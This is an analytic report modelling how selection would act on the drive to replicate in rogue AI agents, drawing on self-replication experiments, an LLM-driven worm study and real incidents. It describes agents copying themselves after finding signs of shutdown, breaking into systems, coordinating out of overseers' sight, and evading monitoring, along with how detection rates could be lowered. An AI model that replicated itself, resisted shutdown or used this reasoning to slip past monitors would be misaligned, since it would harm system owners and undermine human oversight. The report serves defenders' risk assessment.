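# What sets the selection coefficient for the drive to replicate in rogue AI agents

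## What the selection coefficient measures

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on computers without permission and outside the control of the people responsible for it. The agents discussed here are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, use the internet and work on a task for hours or days. Such an agent could in principle copy itself by setting up a working duplicate on another machine, and the duplicate could then do the same. An agent and all the copies descended from it form a lineage.

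Some copies of a rogue AI agent may try harder than others to make further copies. The selection coefficient, written s, measures how fast one type gains on or falls behind another. It is a standard measure in population genetics, where it is used to compare, for example, two strains of bacteria sharing a flask. Here, s is positive if the copies that try harder make up a growing share of all copies, and negative if their share falls.

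### Whether rogue populations exist

As of early December 2026, nobody has documented a self-sustaining population of rogue agents. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue activity into four types. Models have already done two of them, breaking into systems without authorization and breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. The other two, full escape and infiltration by an insider, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". A self-sustaining population of copies would be full escape.

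In October, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. The copying would probably be slow, with a doubling time of days. In their simplified evaluations, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models already completed the whole process.

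Critics argue that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The objection has some force. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that in the GLM-5.2 trials, the model GLM-5.2 spread to other machines was a different one, with 8 billion parameters. An agent that installs another model on eight machines has shown a skill it would need for replication, but it has not copied itself or whatever disposition led it to do the work.

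No one has measured s for rogue agents. The growth rates in the worked examples below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### What a copy inherits

Selection requires differences that copies inherit. Suppose an agent happens to land on a fast machine and makes twice as many copies as its neighbours, but those copies land on ordinary machines. Its lineage gains a one-time increase in numbers, then grows at the same rate as the others. If the agent instead made twice as many copies because of a trait its copies inherit, the advantage would compound with each generation.

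An AI agent can pass on its traits to copies in three ways: through the model's weights, its instructions, and its stored memory. The weights are the numbers set in training that hold most of the model's abilities and dispositions. The instructions are the standing prompt and the program that feeds the model tasks and carries out its commands. The stored memory consists of notes and files that the parent writes and the copy reads.

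Whether a copy inherits a stronger drive to replicate can depend on how it gets its weights. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicating agent could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. If it downloads them, every copy starts from the public version, without any changes that further training made to the parent's weights. A stronger drive could then persist only through instructions or memory.

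In the same Anthropic research, debugging notes passed from one generation to the next raised the deployment success rate from 45% to as much as 84%, 华尔街见闻 reports. Those notes contained know-how, but memory could also pass on a standing instruction to copy more often.

Inheritance also doesn't have to be exact. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models produce their own offspring in a population with 100 places. It tracks copy fidelity, the fraction of a model's offspring that are exact copies of it, and defines fitness as the number of exact copies a model leaves. For rogue agents, the equivalent of copy fidelity would be the fraction of copies that keep the parent's level of drive.

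### Drive and ability

Replication drive (or replication propensity) is how much effort an agent puts into making further copies of itself. The word "drive" doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. One could measure it, for example, as the share of an agent's working time that goes into copying. The symbol p denotes replication drive, scaled so that the common type, the resident, has p = 1. A variant is a rarer type with a different p. For example, a variant with p = 1.2 puts 20% more effort into copying than the resident does.

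An agent's drive to replicate is a tendency, so chance also affects how many copies it makes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a model of natural selection in which each individual takes one of two actions with an inherited probability, which defines its type. Two individuals of the same type can therefore act differently on the same day. Likewise, an agent that makes no copies this week may have the same drive, p, as one that makes three.

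The ability to replicate is separate from the drive to do so. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, replicating onto computing hardware and persisting there. A model could pass every test when told to try, but never attempt any of these steps unprompted.

Something close to this split has turned up outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. One of them scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised an application on the open internet. Yet none of the models tried to copy or exfiltrate itself, the company said, according to Virtualization Review (2026). (Breaking in is only part of what replication takes, so the incidents don't show that those models could have replicated had they tried.)

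In this report, s compares types that differ only in their drive to replicate. Real lineages might differ in other ways too. If the more eager lineage also had better debugging notes, the notes would help it spread, and an observer who credited the whole gain to drive would overestimate s.

### From growth rates to s

Three daily rates describe a type of agent. The copying rate, b, is the number of new working copies made per existing copy per day. The loss rate, d, is the share of existing copies lost per day for any reason: a takedown, a reboot, an owner who throws the device away. The growth rate is the difference between them:

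r = b − d

The copying rate b counts only working copies. An agent that launches ten copies a day, nine of which never run, has a copying rate of 1 per day. *Self-Replicating Language Models* reports an experiment in which the parents of each generation were chosen by how few resources they used to replicate, whether or not their offspring were viable. It concludes that fitness depends on viable descendants, not on replication speed.

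The number of copies can also differ from the number of machines, because one copy can run across several machines. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic's researchers needed fifteen cheap Android TV boxes to run a single 26-billion-parameter model, which produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. Fifteen infected boxes of that kind would count as one copy.

The selection coefficient is the variant's growth rate minus the resident's:

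s = r(variant) − r(resident)

The biologist Luis-Miguel Chevin sets out why this is the right quantity. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, starts from the ratio of the two types, the number of variants divided by the number of residents, which amounts to the odds that a randomly chosen copy is a variant. Over t days at steady rates, the variants multiply by e^(r(variant) × t) and the residents by e^(r(resident) × t). Divide one by the other and the odds have multiplied by

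e^(st)

If a variant grows at 0.30 a day and the resident grows at 0.25, then s = 0.05 a day, and in 30 days the variant's odds rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. A variant that began as 1% of all copies would make up about 4.3% after 30 days. It would reach half after 92 days and 99% after another 92. Its share follows an S-shaped curve, while the logarithm of its odds rises in a straight line.

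If the variant began at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would need about 46 more days to reach any given share. Lo and Zhao (2026) derive the same logarithmic delay for a favoured lineage that starts out rare in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, and call it the seed penalty.

Written out in full, s has a copying part and a loss part:

s = [b(variant) − b(resident)] − [d(variant) − d(resident)]

Suppose the resident makes 0.33 copies a day and loses 0.08, so it grows at 0.25. A variant with a stronger drive to replicate makes 0.40 and loses 0.10, so it grows at 0.30 and has s = 0.05. A variant with a weaker drive that makes only 0.31 copies a day but loses 0.01 also grows at 0.30, so it has the same s. Whether selection favors a stronger drive depends on how b and d each respond to p, which can't be inferred from s alone.

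Unfaithful copying directly reduces the copying part of s. If a tenth of the eager variant's new copies revert to the resident's level of drive, the variant gains 0.36 copies of its own kind per day instead of 0.40, and its s falls from 0.05 to about 0.01.

All of this assumes steady rates, but rates can vary. Chevin notes that s can change with the size of the population or the mix of types in it. For instance, if two types have the same upper limit on their numbers, s tends to zero as the population approaches that limit.

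Learning can also reduce s. In one of Lo and Zhao's models, a lineage with badly adapted behaviour closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passes the improvement on to its descendants. They call this Lamarckian evolution, as opposed to Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behaviour stays fixed. When the gap is small, the lineage's loss of growth is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the best-adapted lineage's advantage to about a quarter. Their model concerns a choice between two actions, not replication drive, but if resident agents could learn how beneficial copying is and pass this on, a variant with a stronger drive to replicate would see its advantage fade before it had taken over.

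When losses are uneven, a lineage can shrink in the long run even if its average growth factor is above 1. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* observes that the instances of an AI lineage share weights and infrastructure. A single failure can therefore hit them all at once. A lineage might triple in a good month and lose 90% of its copies in a bad one, with the two equally likely. Its average monthly growth factor would be 1.55, but one good month and one bad month together would leave it with 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of its original copies. The long-run r is the average of the *logarithm* of the growth factor, the measure Lo and Zhao use, and it is negative for this lineage.

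### Days and generations

Because b and d are rates per day, s is too. Biologists often want selection per generation, so that they can compare a bacterium that divides within the hour with a worm that takes days to mature. Chevin converts s by multiplying it by the generation time, using the resident's generation time if the two types differ. A resident that makes 0.33 copies a day takes about three days to make one, so an s of 0.05 per day is about 0.15 per generation.

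This report gives s per day unless otherwise noted, because defenders need to know how much calendar time they have to respond. If a variant doubles its odds in two weeks, defenders have two weeks to act before that doubling is complete, regardless of how many generations pass. Per-generation figures are useful for comparing agents that copy at very different speeds, or for comparing agents with biological organisms.

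Chevin mainly criticizes the common practice of dividing the two growth rates instead of subtracting them. In the example, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, an apparent 20% advantage for the variant. If both types slow down, to 0.10 and 0.05 a day, the ratio rises to 2, an apparent 100% advantage, although s is still 0.05 and the odds shift as fast as before. Even for cells that split in two and never die, the ratio overstates selection per generation by a factor of about 1.44. Chevin also checked nine articles that measured fitness in continuous time, and six of them didn't publish enough data to calculate s. Reports of growth rates for copying agents should give both rates, not only their ratio.

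### Gaining share in a shrinking population

The selection coefficient compares two types with each other. It carries no information about whether the outbreak as a whole is growing.

Suppose defenders are winning. Residents shrink at 0.20 a day (r = −0.20) and variants at 0.10 a day (r = −0.10). Then s = −0.10 − (−0.20) = 0.10 a day, twice the value in the earlier example. Start with 900 residents and 100 variants. After 30 days about two residents and five variants remain. The variants' share has gone from 10% to roughly 70%, and the outbreak is nearly over. (The ratio of growth rates gets even the direction wrong in this case: −0.10 / −0.20 is 0.5, as though the variant were half as fit.)

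A type can also grow in number while selection acts against it. If the eager type grows at 0.25 a day and the resident at 0.30, s is −0.05, and the stronger drive's share of the population falls even though the eager copies double about every three days.

A variant is dangerous when it can grow under conditions in which the resident can't. Suppose 990 residents shrink at 0.05 a day and 10 variants grow at 0.05 a day. For the first six weeks the total falls, from 1,000 copies to about 200, which looks like good news to a defender who counts only the total. Around day 46 the two types are equally common and the total stops falling. By day 90 it is back above 900, and nearly all of those copies are variants. Throughout, s is 0.10 a day, the same as in the outbreak that died out. The outcomes differ because the variant's own growth rate is positive here and was negative in that outbreak.

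## How effort turns into working copies

An agent with a stronger drive to replicate spends more of its time trying to copy itself. How much faster its lineage grows depends on how many extra attempts it makes, how many of them succeed, and how soon each new copy starts making its own. Researchers have measured success rates in several experiments, a few of which also give a rough idea of how long a new copy takes to start copying. No one has measured how the number of copies rises with drive.

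### Attempts and successes

Let a be the number of attempts an established copy makes per day, and f the chance that an attempt yields a working copy. An established copy then makes a × f working copies a day. With 1.1 attempts a day and a 30% chance of success, it makes 0.33 a day.

Replication has several stages, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. So f is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. With four stages at 80% each, f is 41%. If an agent passes one stage just 10% of the time, f can't exceed 10%, even if the agent never fails at the others.

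The UK's AI Security Institute found this kind of unevenness when it ran RepliBench on seven frontier models in 2025. The models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and to keep their access. The institute cautions that passing every component test would not guarantee a complete replication, because an agent also has to carry out the stages in sequence.

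### The Euler–Lotka equation

A new copy may need hours or days before it makes its first copy. Demographers use the Euler–Lotka equation to account for the similar delay between a person's birth and when they have children.

Suppose a lineage has been growing at a steady rate r. Then x days ago it gained fewer new copies than it gains today, by a factor of e^(−rx). Of the copies that started that day, a fraction l(x) are still running, and each of these makes m(x) working copies today. Adding up the contributions of all ages gives today's new copies. Dividing both sides by today's new copies leaves

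Σ e^(−rx) × l(x) × m(x) = 1

where the sum runs over all ages x, in days. (In continuous time it becomes an integral.) For given l and m, the growth rate is the value of r that makes the sum equal to 1.

Without the factor e^(−rx), the same sum gives R, the number of working copies that an average copy makes in its lifetime. R already allows for copies that defenders or accidents remove early. If every copy makes all its copies at the same age T, the generation time, the equation reduces to R × e^(−rT) = 1, or

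r = ln(R) / T

If each agent makes three copies per lifetime (R) with a generation time (T) of six days, the population grows at ln(3)/6, or 0.18 a day. Doubling R to six raises the growth rate to 0.30 a day, while halving T to three days instead raises it to 0.37.

Doubling R always adds ln(2)/T, or 0.12 a day here, to a lineage's growth rate, while halving the generation time T doubles that rate. Halving T therefore raises growth more than doubling R does when R is above 2, and less when R is between 1 and 2. If R is below 1, the lineage is dying out, and a shorter generation time makes it die out sooner.

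The formula r = b − d is another special case. It holds exactly when new copies start copying at once, at a steady rate, and have the same risk of loss at every age. With a setup delay, b is an average over all existing copies, including those that haven't started yet, so it is lower than a × f. The growth rate then solves

r + d = a × f × e^(−(r + d) × delay)

The delay before a new copy starts replicating can greatly affect selection. In the earlier example, the resident made 0.33 copies a day and lost 0.08, the eager variant made 0.40 and lost 0.10, and s was 0.05 a day. Suppose instead that each new copy needs two days to get established and only then copies at those rates. The resident's growth falls from 0.25 to 0.135 a day and the variant's from 0.30 to 0.145, so s falls to about 0.01, because the delay reduces the value of the variant's extra copies without reducing its extra losses.

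### How often attempts succeed

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 models at Fudan University. An attempt succeeded if it produced a separate copy, with its own model and controlling program, that ran and answered requests. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Among these, the success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Only models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded.

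One success in ten trials is compatible with a true value of f anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The task also left out much of what a rogue agent would face, because the agent already had access to the target, a container on a server that the researchers had prepared.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested replication that also required a break-in. Its agents had to get into a vulnerable machine, install a language model there and start a replica that could repeat the process. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 6–19%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, but both installed Qwen rather than their own weights.

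The 81% applies only to the first generation, because an Opus agent that succeeds leaves behind a Qwen agent, and no Qwen agent in these tests had a success rate above 33%. Suppose each copy makes ten attempts in its lifetime and T is six days. Using 81% for every generation would give growth of 0.35 a day, but using 33% gives 0.20.

These rates can also go out of date quickly. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade also released a public simulator of how such an agent might spread in a worst case. To turn an f measured in a laboratory into a growth curve, any simulator also needs values for how long each copy takes, how many machines are within reach, how many of them the agent can break into, and how fast defenders remove copies. A worst case uses values that favor the agent, so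 its curve is better read as an upper limit on r than as a forecast.

The share of machines that an agent can break into may matter most. The experiment used a chain of intentionally vulnerable systems, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out. If only one machine in 100 on a real network were vulnerable in the same way, an agent with an f of 81% on vulnerable machines would have to try about 123 machines per copy. (Its copying rate need not fall a hundredfold, since ruling out an unsuitable machine may take far less time than breaking into a suitable one.)

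### Spread through a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) provides the most detailed record of spread over time. It describes a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, that uses an open-weight language model to work out a separate plan for each target. The model is small enough to run on a single data-center GPU. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it started copies on 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and the longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations.

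The success rates for the three stages do not all have the same denominator:

| Stage | Success rate | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the machine's actual weakness | 82% | All attempts |
| Gain full control of the machine | 44% | All attempts |
| Start a working copy there | 88% | Machines under the worm's control |

The 88% is 20.4 machines out of the 23.1 that the worm controlled. Multiplying it by 44% gives an f of roughly 0.39, but this estimate is loose because it mixes attempts with machines. The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network that the worm exploited, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses identified. The worm controlled 70% of all 33 machines.

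Most of these copies had no language model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and in the main runs all copies sent their reasoning to a GPU pool provided by the researchers. In a separate test with GPUs attached, the worm installed both the model and the agent in 22 of 32 attempts. That 69% success rate is a better guide than the main runs to how often a copy could operate independently.

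The worm's early growth was linear. It took about five days to reach half the network, so it gained roughly three machines a day, and then it slowed as only the difficult machines remained. With exponential growth, the daily gain would have risen with the number of copies. Instead, a dozen copies spread about as fast as the first few had, so the copying rate per copy fell steeply from the start. An analyst who saw only the first and fifth days might fit an exponential rate of 0.57 a day and predict about 55 copies by day seven, though the network had only 33 machines.

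One likely reason growth followed a straight line is that the copies shared a pool of GPUs. Each target took hundreds of calls to the model, and if the pool was busy, another copy added no capacity to run them. If every new copy had brought its own GPU, growth might have been closer to exponential.

The test conditions also favored the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus, firewall or detection software. Guan and colleagues state that their results don't cover finding rare targets in a hardened network or surviving active monitoring. Nobody was removing copies, so the experiment gives no estimate of d. Without d, we can't tell whether such a worm would have a positive r outside the laboratory.

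### Copying on slow machines

Zhou and Freeman looked at much weaker hardware in their October study for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test of spread, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a network of emulated Android devices in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth, 华尔街见闻 reports. None of the three smaller models given the same job installed a working model, according to 林 (2026), in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*.

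The Dispute Index reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the models had not hacked anything, replicated themselves or shown any agency, and that the researchers had arranged the tests so that they would succeed. He is right that the network test involved no hacking. The emulated devices accepted connections without a login, so the chance of getting in was close to 1 by design. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. It is informative about the later stages, which involve moving files, getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device and starting the next round. Calculating an overall f would require multiplying that result by the chance of getting in.

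The test also left out most of the delay. GLM-5.2 was too big for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and could plan at server speed. A real replicator of this kind would have to plan on the captured devices. The researchers acknowledge this gap, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). By their own rough estimate, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical pace.

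Zhou and Freeman suggest a doubling time of days, which is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet. The growth rate is ln(2) divided by the doubling time, so it would be 0.35 a day for a doubling time of two days and 0.10 a day for a week.

Slow hardware could lengthen T. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that setting up one new Android TV box takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The 15 boxes in Anthropic's demonstration together generate 0.39 tokens a second, so they would need about three days to set up one more. A complete copy of the agent needs 15 new boxes, so the first copy would take about 45 days. To double within days, such an agent would need a smaller model, faster devices, or a way to reuse what worked on the first box so that the other 14 take much less reasoning.

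Copies could plausibly reuse earlier setup work when the machines are alike, for example by inheriting debugging notes. If all else stayed the same, the rise in setup success from 45% to 84% would multiply R by almost 1.9 and, with T at six days, add 0.10 per day to the growth rate. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, according to 华尔街见闻, because the small model failed to produce useful questions.

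### What instructed agents can and can't reveal

In all of these replication tests, researchers set the agents' task. Pan and colleagues instructed each agent to replicate but gave it no procedure. Their standing prompt also told the model to explain the current state, name what it still lacked, note what it had learned and plan three steps ahead. Each successful Palisade agent handed the replication task to its copy, as Live in the Future describes. Guan and colleagues built their worm to reach as many machines as possible.

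An instruction like this keeps effort at a constant high level, so if one model succeeds in 70% of trials and another in 10%, they differ in ability. A model that failed every trial might have tried just as hard as one that passed. The finding that 11 of 32 models replicated is therefore not evidence that only those 11 have a drive to replicate.

To find out how b responds to p, researchers would have to keep the model, its tools and its targets the same and vary only the effort spent on copying. They might have one group of agents spend a tenth of their working time on copying and another group a fifth, then compare the number of working copies. Comparing different models wouldn't isolate the effect of effort, because a more capable model may also put more effort into copying.

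Pan and colleagues ran one scenario that comes closer to measuring drive. They gave the agent an unrelated task and let it find signs that people intended to shut it down. They report cases in which the agent then copied itself without being told to. This shows that some agents will replicate in order to finish another task. Estimating a model's drive would require knowing how often it copies itself in this scenario and how often it does so without signs of a shutdown.

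The drive to replicate can also come from a person. Experts told Live Science that they worry less about an AI system spreading on its own than about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. In Palisade's setup, each copy receives the prompt, so later copies would inherit an order to replicate as reliably as any trait in the weights. The source of the drive makes no difference to selection as long as copies inherit it.

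### Why extra effort brings diminishing returns

Doubling the effort put into copying will usually less than double the growth rate. The formula r = ln(R)/T already implies this for the number of copies. With T at six days, going from three copies per lifetime to four adds 0.05 a day to r, whereas going from nine to ten adds less than 0.02. Because growth compounds, one more copy at the end of a six-day wait adds little to the growth rate when copies are already multiplying quickly.

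Effort can also shorten T, but only the part of T that depends on effort. Files take time to transfer and software takes time to install, however eager the agent is. Suppose that half of a six-day generation consists of such waiting and that the other half shrinks in proportion to effort, with R fixed at 3:

| Effort (p) | Days of waiting | Days of work | T | r per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.18 |
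| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.37 |

Doubling effort raises growth by a third in this example. Even unlimited effort can only double it.

Targets also vary in difficulty, and the easy ones tend to be attacked first. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the worm gained full control in 15 of 17 attempts on one machine with a recently disclosed flaw and in 13 of 27 on another. An agent with time for only a few attempts can stick to machines like the first, but with more attempts it has to move on to harder ones, so its average f falls. It may also waste attempts on machines that other copies are already working on, unless the copies coordinate, as the worm's copies did by reserving targets and sharing what they learned.

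Haste can lower f too. In two-thirds of the worm's failures to gain control, it had found the weakness and chosen a suitable approach, but the code was faulty. An agent that responds to a stronger drive by rushing through more attempts would probably make more of these mistakes. One that took time to check its work would make fewer attempts but might end up with more copies.

Effort also has a ceiling. If p measures the share of working time spent copying, relative to the resident's share, and the resident spends 60% of its time copying, no variant can exceed p = 1.67. Well before that point, the variant would cut into the time it needs for other things, such as keeping its access to the machine or paying for computing power.

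At low levels of effort, returns can increase instead. An agent that gives up one hour into a five-hour installation makes no copies, but with a little more persistence it could make several. Failed attempts can also leave behind useful notes. Copying might therefore rise steeply with drive at first and flatten later, in which case extra effort would add the most copies for agents that try least.

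The sign of s can depend on how flat the curve is at the resident's level of effort. Suppose a variant puts in 20% more effort than the resident and has a loss rate of 0.10 a day, compared with the resident's 0.08. If copying rises in proportion, from 0.33 to 0.40 a day, s is 0.05. If 20% more effort yields only 10% more copies, s drops to about 0.01. The variant needs at least 6% more copies to break even, or about 14% more with the two-day setup delay from the earlier example.

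## How copying activity leads to detection and removal

Each copying attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the agent. A variant with a stronger drive to replicate will therefore usually have a higher loss rate as well as a higher copying rate.

### Building up the loss rate

Some losses happen however little an agent copies. An owner wipes the machine, for instance, or a defender spots a model running on it. The background loss rate, h, covers these. Copying attempts add a further loss with three factors: the number of attempts per day (a), the chance that someone notices a given attempt (q), and the chance that notice leads to removal of the copy (u). The loss rate is then

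d = h + a × q × u

In an invented example, h = 0.02, a = 10, q = 0.5% and u = 0.6. If 3.3% of the ten daily attempts succeed, the copying rate is 0.33, as for the resident in the earlier examples. Defenders notice such a copy 0.05 times a day on average and remove it at a rate of 0.03 a day. Adding the background loss h gives d = 0.05. At a constant loss rate, the mean life of a copy is 1/d, or 20 days. Doubling the attempts to 20 a day raises d to 0.08 and cuts the mean life to 12.5 days. The mean life falls by less than half because the background loss stays the same.

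A small q doesn't protect an agent for long. In this example, each attempt has a 99.5% chance of going unnoticed, but the chance that all 140 attempts made in two weeks go unnoticed is only about 50%.

### Signals that penalize a stronger drive

Copying produces signals such as traffic to unfamiliar machines, failed logins and newly opened accounts, and an agent that makes more attempts produces more of them. Running a model also produces signals, such as a busy processor and a higher electricity bill, but these are much the same whether or not the agent is copying itself, so losses from them belong in h.

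Only the signals from copying affect selection on drive, because s depends on the difference between the two types' loss rates. For example, the resident above might compete with a variant that has p = 1.2 and makes 12 attempts a day. Defenders could get better at spotting running models, which might raise h to 0.05, or twice as good at noticing copying attempts, which would raise q to 1%.

| | Resident's loss rate | Variant's loss rate | Difference |
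|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| Better at spotting running models | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Better at noticing copying attempts | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.012 |

Both improvements do the same damage to a population of residents. But the first leaves s unchanged, while the second lowers it by 0.006 a day. (Whether the variant still comes out ahead depends on how many extra copies its effort yields.)

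The penalty can be much steeper if defenders react to patterns of activity. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm only after more than 15 attempts in a day, and attempts come at random. A resident that averages 10 attempts a day sets off the alarm on about 5% of days, the same detection rate as before. A variant that averages 12, which is 20% more, sets it off on about 16% of days, roughly three times as often.

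Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an intrusion in roughly this way in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring flagged the attack by correlating several signals, and the log of the attackers' actions contained more than 17,000 events. If an alarm depends on a combination of signals, the chance that an agent's next action triggers it depends on what the agent has already done. It would therefore be misleading to divide one detection by 17,000 events and put q at about 0.006% per event.

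It also matters whether the rate is measured per action or per copying attempt, because a single attempt can involve hundreds of actions, as it did for the worm that Guan and colleagues built. At 0.006% per action, an attempt that takes only 85 actions has a q of 0.5%.

### Linked removals

Copies often depend on the same accounts, payment methods or servers. If one account pays for several copies, a hosting company can stop them all by closing it. Linked removals, L, is the average number of copies of the same lineage lost when defenders catch one of them, including the one they caught. It multiplies the loss from copying attempts:

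d = h + a × q × u × L

With L = 1, this is the earlier formula. With L = 4, the loss from copying attempts rises from 0.03 to 0.12 a day, so d is 0.14 and the mean life falls from 20 days to about seven. Three quarters of that 0.12 comes from other copies' attempts, so a copy that makes no attempts is still at considerable risk.

Linked removals also increase the losses caused by a stronger drive to replicate. With L = 4, a lineage that makes 20% more attempts loses an extra 2.4% of its copies a day, compared with 0.6% when L = 1. This assumes that all the linked copies share the stronger drive. If some don't, part of the extra loss falls on other types.

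L can grow with the lineage. Suppose a tenth of a lineage always depends on the same account. At 10 copies L is 1, and at 100 copies it is 10, which brings the loss rate to 0.32 a day. With a copying rate of 0.33, the lineage would stop growing at about 100 copies, even though the defenders had not got any better at noticing attempts.

Copies that shared less would have a lower L, but without the kind of coordination Guan and colleagues' worm uses, more of their attempts would probably fail or duplicate one another.

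Removals can also be uneven in ways that an average L doesn't show. Defenders might take down one copy at a time for months and then remove an entire lineage in an afternoon. The formula works best when a lineage is much larger than any single removal.

### How quickly developers notice

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether rogue agents could survive inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, summarized in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR found that agents at all four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" that ran without the company's knowledge, but were unlikely to keep it hidden from an investigation.

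For the study, David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing a malicious Claude. Rein did not expect the company's monitoring to catch any particular rogue action reliably. But the model would need many actions to achieve anything significant, and Rein estimated that the company would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. The formula predicts this when q is small and a is large. An agent that took 100 risky actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of detection, would go unnoticed for ten days on average.

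Agents at the time were also poor judges of what would get them caught. Rein compiled 32 strategies for getting around the monitoring, half of them effective and half not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones, 80,000 Hours reports. A model that can't recognize a risky approach will have a higher q than its technical skill would suggest.

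These findings apply to companies that keep cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and employ people to read them. The owner of an infected TV box has none of this. The findings also date from early 2026, and both agents and defenses have improved since then. For example, Anthropic took at most a day to fix one of the gaps Rein found.

Even a developer can take months to notice what its model has done. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had been testing the model on randomly selected websites, according to KYW Newsradio's *PPD receives false unsolved homicide report from Anthropic AI model* (2026). The company discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A lineage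 of copies that doubled every week would grow more than a thousandfold in 72 days.

The police department's system had flagged the tip as spam, which blocked the message, but nobody stopped the agent. Blocking an attempt lowers its chance of success, f in the formula, but raises the loss rate only if someone traces the attempt to its source. One web form submission is much harder to notice than a series of break-ins, so the case is weak evidence about q for copying.

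Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An attempt that everyone misses can still lead to removal later if the logs survive and someone has a reason to search them, such as another company's disclosure.

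### From notice to removal

The incident OpenAI disclosed, the attack on Hugging Face, shows how long removal can lag behind detection. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

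OpenAI launched these agents itself, so this was not an outbreak of self-replication. It does, however, provide a dated record of what defenders noticed and how they responded. The technical report by OpenAI describes four occasions on which the company noticed something wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents kept using the board |
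| June 27 | Network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff let the run continue |
| July 5 | An overloaded server, which agents had compromised | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked credentials, then resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, by July 23, had shut down the whole model family |

If only a full shutdown counts as removal, one of the four notices led to removal, so u is 25%. If the partial response of July 5 also counts, u is 50%. Four notices are too few for a reliable estimate, because one removal in four is compatible with a true u anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The notices also weren't independent, since they all involved the same company and related activity.

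On June 27 the responders investigated and traced the activity to the right source. METR expects that a rogue deployment wouldn't survive an investigation, but this depends on the investigators then deciding to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The removal on July 5 didn't last, and agents had a new message board running by July 8. On July 19, agents using a different model regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. An estimate of u should count only removals that keep a copy from coming back, because a lineage loses very little if defenders clear a machine and the agent returns the next day.

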